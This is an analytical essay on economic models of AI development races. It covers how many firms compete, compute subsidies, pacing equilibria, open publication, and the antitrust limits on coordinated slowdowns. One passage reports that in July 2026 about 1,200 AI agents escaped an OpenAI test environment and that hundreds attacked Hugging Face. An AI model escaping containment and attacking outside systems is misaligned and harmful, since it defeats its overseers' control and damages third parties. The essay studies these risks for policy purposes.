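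The winner of the race might not want to pay what it pledged. Bova and colleagues propose a pledge that takes effect only if every competitor signs, which addresses the worry that others will stay out. But AGI might make the winner powerful enough to ignore a court, and the proposal does not address that. If nobody expects the winner to keep the pledge, it does nothing to improve safety during the race.

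Tan thinks rivals need to share the prize even if they can monitor each other perfectly. Monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to deploying, but near the end, a side that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. The same problem arises in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when a race is close and decisive. In both models, a smaller prize for coming first would make the problem less severe.

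### How much depends on the simplifications

In most of these models, one winner gets most of the benefit. A commercial race probably looks different, since several companies can sell similar models at a profit. The fear of losing everything is more plausible in a race between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a key question whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and points out that worry about this could lead even responsible developers to cut corners. The worry can have this effect even if it is mistaken.

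Gan uses a less extreme prize and three companies, but the race is still very fast. A common rule chosen for the companies' joint benefit would lengthen the race from 18 to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. On average, Gan attributes 65 percent of this difference in risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to the externality. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the contest's share is 44 percent. These shares depend partly on how strong Gan assumed the contest to be.

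The assumption that safety always reduces speed matters at least as much. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Some precautions probably don't slow a developer at all, because it also needs its systems to be reliable enough to sell or to use in its own research. Suppose that safety up to 0.5, half the maximum, doesn't reduce speed. A follower then gains no speed by going below 0.5, so a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can adopt a safety level of 0.7 without falling behind. The chance of disaster falls from 60 to 30 percent with no agreement and no change in enmity. This is a good argument for research that reduces how much safety slows development, although the models of Stafford and colleagues suggest that such research may also tempt states to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

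Spending more on safety is not always enough if the pace of development stays the same. In Gan's model, requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent.

Tan assumes two identical rivals, and says that his result should hold with more of them. It should also hold if one rival has more to lose from a disaster than the other, since each compares its own loss from going first with its own loss from coming second. A difference in timing is a bigger problem for the result. Suppose that a side that holds back gains a year before its rival deploys, and that the probability of alignment rises from 80 to 84 percent in that year. With $D=20$, the value needed to make going first worthwhile rises from 1.25 to 2.25, and with $D=40$ it rises to 3.25. The size of the disaster matters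 again because, in this case, waiting makes a disaster less likely.

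## How the number of firms, their resources and open publication change the race

Governments can influence how many firms compete to build advanced AI and how much each can spend. They can approve or block mergers, ration computing power, subsidise some firms or start a project of their own. Any of these measures can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms there are and how the danger arises.

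### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources, such as staff and computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes the firm more likely to reach AGI first. Putting more into safety lowers the probability that AGI leads to a catastrophe when it arrives, but delays its arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to a catastrophe.

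A small invented race gives the same pattern. The first firm to reach AGI wins a prize worth 1 if nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. A firm that puts a share $z$ of its resources into speed has a probability $z/2$ of causing a catastrophe if it wins. If the whole industry put everything into speed, AGI would take four years on average. The firms discount at 5 percent a year. With $N$ identical firms, each chooses $z$ so that

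$$1-2z=\delta\left(\frac{1-z/2}{N}-\frac{z}{2}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the benefit of a little more speed. Winning is worth $1-z$ on average, and the firm subtracts another $z$ because extra speed also makes its other possible wins more dangerous. The right-hand side is the value of letting the race go on. The bracket is the value a firm expects when AGI arrives, whoever builds it, and $\delta$ reduces this because the firm has to wait.

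| Firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Value of the race to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 14.5% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 44% | 22.1% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 50% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 53% | 26.5% | −0.06 |
| 10 | 58% | 29.1% | −0.16 |

A firm with no rivals will still get the prize later if it waits. As the number of rivals grows, a firm that waits is more likely to lose the prize to one of them while still sharing the danger, so winning soon matters more.

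The critical market size in this example is three firms. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.06 by racing, but a firm that dropped out while the other three kept racing would expect to lose 0.18, so it stays in. The critical size here is 2 plus the value of the prize divided by a firm's loss from a catastrophe. If that loss were nine times the value of the prize, even three firms would be too many. If it were only a tenth of the prize, the critical size would be 12. Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below its critical size.

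Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In its model, two rivals are the worst case, and additional ones make everyone more careful. Each player decides how few restrictions to put on its technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but past some unknown point they kill everyone. This danger depends only on the most reckless player's choice, so a more careful player gives up strength without making anyone safer. In equilibrium all players are equally reckless, and the one who most wants to win sets the level.

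If winning is worth $\pi$ times as much as a catastrophe is bad, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the contest favours the stronger technology, Polborn's numerical example gives the probability of catastrophe $P$ as

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{(N-1)\,\alpha\pi}{N(N+\pi)}$$

At $\pi=0.1$ and $\alpha=3$, this is 6.7 percent with two players and 2.6 percent with ten. The formula only rules out small increases in recklessness, and with ten players one of them would gain by nearly doubling its own. The lowest risk that removes this temptation as well is about 3.4 percent, so the result survives in a weaker form. (Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too.)

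The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe. In the invented race, a firm's carelessness does harm only if the firm wins, and each firm is less likely to win as rivals join. In Polborn's model, a player can destroy everyone whether or not it wins. With ten players, a small gain in strength rarely decides the contest, but the player who takes it still bears the full risk of dying. A merger is therefore more likely to improve safety if the main danger comes from the winner's system than if any careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

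### Computing power and subsidies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but reduces the danger below the critical market size and increases it above. In the invented race, doubling every firm's resources slightly lowers the risk with two firms, from 22.1 to 21.4 percent, and slightly raises it with four, from 26.5 to 26.8 percent. With two firms, the arrival of AGI benefits each firm on average, even allowing for the chance of losing, so a firm that expects it sooner has less reason to gamble on winning at once. With four firms, its arrival harms each firm on average, so bringing it closer makes each more eager to be the one that at least gets the prize.

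A limit on computing power therefore delays AGI in both cases, but with few firms it also makes AGI more dangerous. The delay might still be worth the added danger if people outside the firms used the time well. In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

Whether computing power helps also depends on the technology. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, according to

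$$p=BX_p^{\,\beta},\qquad s=AX_s^{\,\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power that goes into performance $p$ and safety $s$, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Safety is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so $s=9$ means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent $\theta$ describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

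Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half, and that a developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster quadruples its computing power for both purposes. That chance rises to about 93 percent if $\theta$ is 0.5, but falls to 86 percent if $\theta$ is 1.5. The equilibria that Jensen and colleagues computed follow the same pattern. When developers are identical, more expensive computing power improves safety only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. A tax on chips would therefore help if capable systems are much harder to make safe than weak ones, and would do harm otherwise.

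A government could also subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can't compete, so the developer can invest freely in safety and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. A small subsidy can raise the risk if it goes to a developer that is behind, because it brings the competitors closer together and gives both more reason to neglect safety. When safety measures greatly reduce performance, it is usually better to subsidise the leader.

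Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire if it is only somewhat more cautious than the others. Its competitors may take more extra risks to catch up than the cautious developer would have taken if one of them had received the money. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen (writing as quevivasbien) concludes that changing prices alone isn't especially promising. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better, though the model doesn't cover them.

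### Binding promises and a cautious public project

A firm that can credibly promise to go slowly may persuade its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can leave all the firms better off. In the invented race with four firms, suppose one firm commits to putting 45 percent of its resources into speed instead of 53. The others then cut their share slightly, to 52 percent, because they have less to fear from losing to a safer rival. The firm that made the promise expects to lose 0.057 instead of 0.059. If it promises to put only 20 percent into speed, the overall risk falls from 26.5 to 23.5 percent, but its own expected loss grows to 0.089 because it now seldom wins, so a private firm would choose the weaker promise.

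A government could accept the stronger one, which is one argument for the public project the three economists consider. A project that puts safety first might reach AGI more safely, and it would make private firms more cautious in the meantime. Switzerland is pursuing a similar model, according to UChicago Harris. The project won't have much effect unless the firms believe it could win. It must also stay cautious if it falls behind, even though politicians may then question its funding.

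### Safety from having no rivals

The safest cases in several of these models have one dominant developer, which many people would find frightening for other reasons. Jensen and colleagues' large subsidy works because nobody can challenge the firm that receives it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a warning that a company with a decisive advantage in AI could turn its economic dominance into political control, up to "a world government dictatorship". The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* presents the choice between one dominant AI power and many as a dilemma for its guest, Zvi Mowshowitz.

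In the invented race, going from four firms to one reduces the risk of catastrophe by 12 percentage points. Someone who considers a lasting dictatorship as bad as a catastrophe would accept this change only if it raised the chance of dictatorship by no more than 12 points. Someone who considers dictatorship half as bad would accept an increase of up to 24 points. None of the models estimates how likely a dominant developer is to seize power or whether a government could stop it, so they can't show that consolidation is desirable overall.

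Consolidation may also weaken ordinary safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead firms to prevent many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it also argues that firms neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports that they have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. A rule that limits every firm's speed could deal with that problem while leaving several firms to compete for customers, if competition law allows firms to agree on such a rule.

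### Three reasons to hurry

Gan tries to measure how much difference such a rule would make. In his model, each firm decides what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable during a dangerous period he calls takeoff, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Going faster shortens the period but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger.

Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard. A firm that arrives a month earlier gains the discount rate $r$, because it waits less for its profits, and improves its chance of winning the main commercial prize. It counts only $1/N$ of the added hazard. In equilibrium the firms speed up until

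$$V=\underbrace{r}_{\text{discounting}}+\underbrace{(N-1)r}_{\text{externality}}+\underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{contest}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the firms have at stake, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan uses three firms, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a $\pi$ of one half and a $\kappa$ of 0.075, which gives a firm one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals a 55 percent chance of winning. The three terms are then 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percent a month. A racing firm will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule that serves the firms' joint interest, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

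The common rule lengthens takeoff to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 6 percent, or to 4 percent if the firms also put a quarter of their computing power into safety. Making the prize independent of speed would by itself lower the probability to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement from the common rule. But if each firm first had to take into account all the hazard from its own research, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and then making the prize independent of speed would provide only 39 percent of the improvement.

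The order matters because a firm that counts a third of the danger acts as if every private reason for speed, including the prize, were three times as strong. The contest's 65 percent share is the average of the two orders. When the full-speed probability is 25 percent, its share is 44 percent, the average of 69 percent if the contest goes first and 20 percent if it goes second.

### Where the numbers come from

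The 18 months and the three firms, like the 75 percent, come from the AI Futures Project's scenario and are not estimates. Gan sets the value of safety research using a judgement from the same scenario, that strict safety regulation would lower the risk to 40 percent. He then sets the strength of the contest to match an assumed research share of one half.

Any motive that the model leaves out, such as disbelief in the danger, is therefore counted as part of the contest. If the danger at full speed were 10 percent, discounting and the externality would make the firms race even harder than Gan assumes, without any prize for speed. A company that believes the danger is 10 percent might race that hard even if the true figure were 75 percent.

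The calibration also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no contest strength then makes spending half on research an equilibrium. If the same total danger falls within nine months, each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous, so going slowly adds more exposure, while the benefit of extra safety knowledge hardly changes. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as before, the firms still race, putting all the computing power that isn't reserved for safety, 95 percent of the total, into research.

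The 69 months also depend on the strong assumption that the firms' computing power keeps doubling every six months, even though the common rule cuts the share for capability research to 0.06 percent. Takeoff still ends because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold over the period. Investors might not pay for that much hardware if the firms hardly improved their products. A rule that could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months would lower the probability much less, from 75 to 47 percent.

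Gan also varies the number of firms. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two firms, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Each new firm brings its own computing power, so these figures don't show what happens when more firms share a fixed amount. Gan assumes here that, at a given pace, the industry's total hazard is the same however many firms there are. If each new firm adds its own hazard instead, firms may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five firms.

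### One firm's restraint and the White House Accord

If one of the three firms slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three firms.

Rivals slow down in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account, but they don't always do so in Gan's model. When $N$ firms are evenly matched, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing only if the prize is worth more than $N(N-2)$ times the rest of a firm's value. That threshold is three times for three firms and eight times for four. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up.

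Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement fits Bueno de Mesquita's explanation that firms ask for industry-wide rules because one firm's restraint achieves little.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it won't slow the race, because it neither limits speed nor reduces what each firm gains from going faster. Writing the same controls into law would not change this. The audits could lead firms to do more safety research, but the firms would offset part of the safety gain by going faster. For example, if a quarter of their computing power were reserved for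 safety, racing firms would put all the rest into capability research.

This verdict assumes that audits never cause delays. If an auditor's objection could delay a training run or a release, the accord would limit speed in practice, though a voluntary agreement gives auditors little power to enforce their objections. Gan acknowledges that the model does not address how well the oversight would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures are effective over the long term.

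### Publishing the research

Open publication also slows the race in Gan's model. If every firm immediately publishes its findings about capability, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. This removes both the contest and the externality. With three firms, each firm's research accounts for a third of the effect on both everyone's arrival date and the shared hazard, so each firm weighs the two in the same proportion as a common rule would. The firms then choose the slow pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

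This openness differs from that in the 2013 race model, where teams learned how strong their rivals were but not how to match them. It also has to be nearly complete. If a firm could withhold its findings for three months, the head start would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.25, and part of the contest would return. Research that a firm never publishes has the same effect, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that a firm was withholding any.

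Foreign rivals are a larger problem, and Gan leaves them out. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends that the United States protect its technological secrets from Chinese espionage and preserve its lead in computing power for as long as possible. Publishing everything would give up the secrets and leave only the lead in computing power. If Chinese developers used American findings but published none of their own, they could get ahead, and the race would resume between countries. Gan's result would apply to that race only if Chinese developers published too. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to propose that both countries publish, but one that fears a close race might.

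Publication also helps people who want to misuse AI. Someone without much computing power can do little with findings alone, but a finding that makes training cheaper lowers the barrier to building a system, and a firm that releases a finished model removes most of it. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby describes a trilemma in which governments must encourage innovation, prevent a national security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public. Open publication might reduce the danger that a hurried developer loses control of its system but increase the danger that someone uses a similar system to make a pathogen.

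Firms could publish their safety research and keep the rest secret, which would help foreign rivals and people planning an attack much less than publishing everything would. But the firms would still be racing each other. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 66 percent, because the firms respond by speeding up. If they kept to their old pace, it would fall to 63 percent.

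## When rivals slow down without being forced to

In most of the race models so far, each firm chooses its speed or its precautions once. Real developers can watch their rivals and respond. A firm that expects its rivals to match any change in its speed has a reason for restraint that those models leave out.

### A race in which firms can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety, which stands for alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed $g$, slower than full speed. There is no danger unless the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. When it does, both firms face a hazard that depends on the size of the gap. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

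If the firms have capabilities $A_1$ and $A_2$, the first one earns

$$e^{aA_1-bA_2}$$

per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate $a$, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate $b$. Since $a$ is larger than $b$, both firms earn more when both advance.

Suppose that the firms are level with each other and with safety. They can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. If both pace, each gives up $(1-g)a$ of growth from its own progress but avoids $(1-g)b$ of losses from its rival's, so the net cost is $(1-g)(a-b)$. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full $(1-g)a$. Lost growth and hazard reduce the value of a business in the same way, so a firm can compare these costs directly with the hazard it would escape. Because the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant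 hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. There are three regions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(a-b)$ | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)a$ | Pacing, but not racing |

In one of the paper's examples, $a=2$, $b=1$ and $g=\tfrac12$, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the firms can end up either both pacing or both racing. At a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 times a firm's initial rate of profit and racing about 0.345. Both firms would do better if they both paced, but if each expects the other to race, they race.

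The numbers in the example are arbitrary. In an invented industry that is closer to AI, a year at full speed multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 if its rival stands still ($a=1$) but raises it by only 5 percent if the rival keeps up ($b=0.95$). With $g=\tfrac12$, the cutoffs are hazards of 2.5 and 50 percent a year. The middle region is so wide because these firms mostly take business from each other, so they gain little by racing together, but either would lose a lot by slowing down alone.

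Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace themselves. The firms wouldn't want an agreement to slow down even if someone could enforce it, so any restraint would have to come from outside the industry.

### Slowing down alone

In the middle region, a firm that is sure its rival will always race should race too. In the example, the leader is exactly at the level of safety and has a lead of 0.1. If it paces at half speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader faces no danger, and its profit stays flat because the gains from its own progress equal the losses from its rival's. This period is worth 0.1504 times the leader's initial rate of profit, and the race that follows is worth another 0.1892. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at the start.

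If the rival also slowed down once it had caught up, the same slowdown by the leader would be worth 0.370, and the leader should slow down. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader should slow down for a while even if it knows the rival will keep racing, because a short period of safety is then worth more than the lead.

Only the leader has this option. If a firm that is level with a racing rival slows down, the rival takes the lead and the hazard stays the same.

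Pacing is easier to sustain if firms are patient, the hazard is high or safety advances quickly. Two kinds of safety research can therefore have opposite effects. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability exceeds safety. If researchers raise the speed of safety progress, $g$, from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff falls to 0.8, which is below the hazard, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If they instead reduce the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4, lasting restraint becomes impossible. This resembles Stafford and colleagues' result that states have an incentive to deploy a technology sooner when it is safer. Even very fast progress in safety doesn't always rule out a race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as capability moves further beyond safety, racing remains an equilibrium for some such hazards however close $g$ gets to 1.

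### The threat that sustains pacing

Each firm keeps to the slower pace because the other would speed up if it didn't. In the simplest version, both race forever once either speeds up. If the rival responds at once, the firm that sped up first gains no lead and gets 0.345 from racing instead of 0.4 from the shared slower pace. The threat is credible in the middle region because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race.

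Racing forever is an extreme response to one lapse. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a milder response, in which the firm that has fallen behind races only until it catches up. The leader can wait for it, and then both can return to the pace of safety.

This threat works only if firms can restart. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent. With the same profit formula and a hazard that rises as the race goes on, the firms race until the hazard reaches $a$, even if they can observe each other perfectly. Both would do better if they stopped at $a-b$, but a firm that did so could not restart to punish a rival that carried on, so neither stops that early.

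Pacing also has to begin early enough. If capability is already far ahead of safety, a pause means a long period of danger without growth. Suppose that in the invented industry the hazard is 5 percent a year whenever capability exceeds safety. Two evenly matched firms would pause if safety could catch up within about 4.6 years, and would otherwise race.

Cooperation between the firms can also endanger everyone else. In some cases with a constant hazard, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the level of safety than by pacing. Each accepts the danger during its rival's turn in return for a profitable turn of its own.

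### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag $L$, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and build a lead of $(1-g)L$. Once the rival notices, it races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are now at full speed.

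In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. In the invented industry, the longest lag it can survive is about 7.5 months if the hazard is a constant 5 percent a year and about 19 months if it is 10 percent. The limit is longer when the hazard is higher because a lead gained in secret is worth less if a catastrophe is more likely to end it soon. The independent evaluators that Amodei proposes placing inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

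The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret takes on the risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival and everyone else are also exposed to a danger they cannot see.

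A delay in learning that a rival has stopped can also keep firms from stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival learns that a firm has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the rival's work continues to create danger. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, in which catastrophe is certain.

Faster news of a rival's stop doesn't always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival would never stop. In their example, a race carries a hazard of 1 per unit of time, taken here as a year, and the firms discount at 10 percent. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes three years on average, the firms can still both stop at an agreed time. If it takes one year, each prefers to carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither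 stops. If it takes six months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a willing rival would soon follow.

Such low trust is enough in this example because a race is so deadly. The warning about faster news also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A company can restart a paused training run, so the problem is more likely to arise with steps that are hard to reverse, such as dismantling a data centre.

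### Whether greater danger slows a race

In Tan's model of deployment, a larger disaster does not affect when the rivals deploy, but in *Racing to Ruin* greater danger ends the race sooner. In one of that paper's examples, where firms compete for shares of a prize and can observe each other perfectly, doubling the initial hazard halves the longest time the race can last.

The models differ mainly in how much a firm can reduce its own risk by holding back. Suppose that holding back costs a firm $G$ and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by $s$, and that a catastrophe would cost the firm $D$. It holds back if

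$$sD>G$$

In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway and creates the same danger, so $s$ is zero and no value of $D$ is large enough. A firm considering leaving a race in a market above the critical size is in a similar position, because the race will continue without it.

If the rival might follow a side that holds back, $s$ is the chance that it does multiplied by the danger this would remove, so a larger $D$ makes holding back more attractive. This is why, in the example based on Tan's model, a larger disaster encouraged restraint once the rival was no longer certain to deploy. The threshold at which the two-player dilemma became a stag hunt works similarly, since greater danger encourages a side to pause only if it has some reason to expect its rival to pause.

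Part of the disagreement is over what "greater danger" means, since it can mean a larger loss or a higher probability of losing. Tan's result concerns the size of the loss, but his rivals do hold out for a larger prize if AGI is less likely to be aligned. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, greater danger means a higher hazard.

Evidence of danger should therefore slow two or three developers who can watch each other more than it slows a large field in which somebody will carry on regardless. Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so they don't show how quickly this effect weakens as more firms join.

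### Whether pacing is a cartel

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep their speed low in the same way that firms can keep prices high. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may both charge too much without discussing it, because each knows the other would match a price cut within the hour. Hidden progress undermines pacing just as secret discounts undermine this arrangement.

When Anthropic and OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, several critics said the companies wanted a cartel. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the request for an exemption from antitrust (US competition) law was a pretext for building one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's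 *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the accompanying regulation would hurt new companies, which could less easily afford to comply than established ones.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company that wanted the whole industry to slow down would have good reason to ask for both, because either could help restrain its rivals.

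Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing, and dropping that assumption gives the critics some support. Real developers spend enormous sums, partly to take customers from each other. They could save money by slowing down together even if AI were perfectly safe, and the same threat of a renewed race would keep each of them from speeding up again. A developer's willingness to slow down is therefore weak evidence that it believes AI is dangerous.

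The main reply is that price-fixing only takes money from customers, whereas avoiding a catastrophe also saves their lives. Customers still lose by waiting longer for better products. Jones's figures give a rough idea of when this trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose pacing cuts consumption growth from 10 to 5 percent a year and removes the risk of catastrophe. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, customers gain when that risk is above about 0.8 percent a year.

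The firms in the invented industry prefer pacing only when the hazard is above 2.5 percent a year. Between 0.8 and 2.5 percent, customers would want more restraint than the firms do, the opposite of what one expects from a cartel. Below 0.8 percent, a slowdown would harm customers, and the firms might still want it to save on development. People therefore have good reason to object to pacing if they think the danger is negligible, and to want it if they put the danger at several percent a year.

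Share prices are weak evidence about whether the rivals are acting as a cartel. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI stocks fell after the chief executives' statements, whereas a profitable cartel should raise the value of its members. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet have publicly traded shares, and companies that sell chips to developers would lose from a slowdown whether or not the developers had formed a cartel.

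### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Firms that watch and imitate each other have not necessarily made an agreement. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit coordination on prices in a concentrated market is not in itself unlawful, and the same reasoning would presumably apply to the pace of AI development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says a developer's independent decision to pause raises little antitrust concern. According to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI claimed to have made such decisions, pointing to their companies' voluntary pauses.

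But firms that are already racing may need to talk to change what they expect of each other, and talking may create an agreement. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. They claim the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

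A formal pact would carry more antitrust risk. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. A pact to stop developing and releasing products might fall into this group. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

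Safety is an uncertain defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't their customers. But the companies could be in court for years before they knew the answer, and a successful plaintiff can collect triple damages.

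David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks the law would protect them as ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project. For example, companies that developed safety tests together might agree not to release a model until it had passed. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timelines.

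The agreements that are easiest to defend let companies set their own timelines, leaving them free to race, so these agreements may do little to slow development. Felstead discusses a compromise proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor. If a model failed the auditor's tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and the others would pause work on similar models. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct pact, though one company's failure would still restrict another's output.

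Competition law can also punish firms for agreeing to be less careful. The European Commission fined carmakers about \$1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that in cases about pricing software, the Commission does not have to prove a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. Developers that told each other about their unreleased models to shorten the lag could therefore face legal risks in Europe. Reporting to an independent evaluator or a government would probably be safer.

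US companies have had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the competition agencies withdrew their guidelines. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026, but *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article from later that year, reports that they had not issued one. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, wants the agencies to restore protection for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, and to allow 25 percent for joint research. The leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed both limits.

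Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption, and one warns that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Many of the experts would welcome guidance such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter would not prevent lawsuits by customers or state attorneys general.

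The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capability thresholds, but he considers it the least likely solution in the near term. Such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

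## How people, language models, companies and governments have behaved

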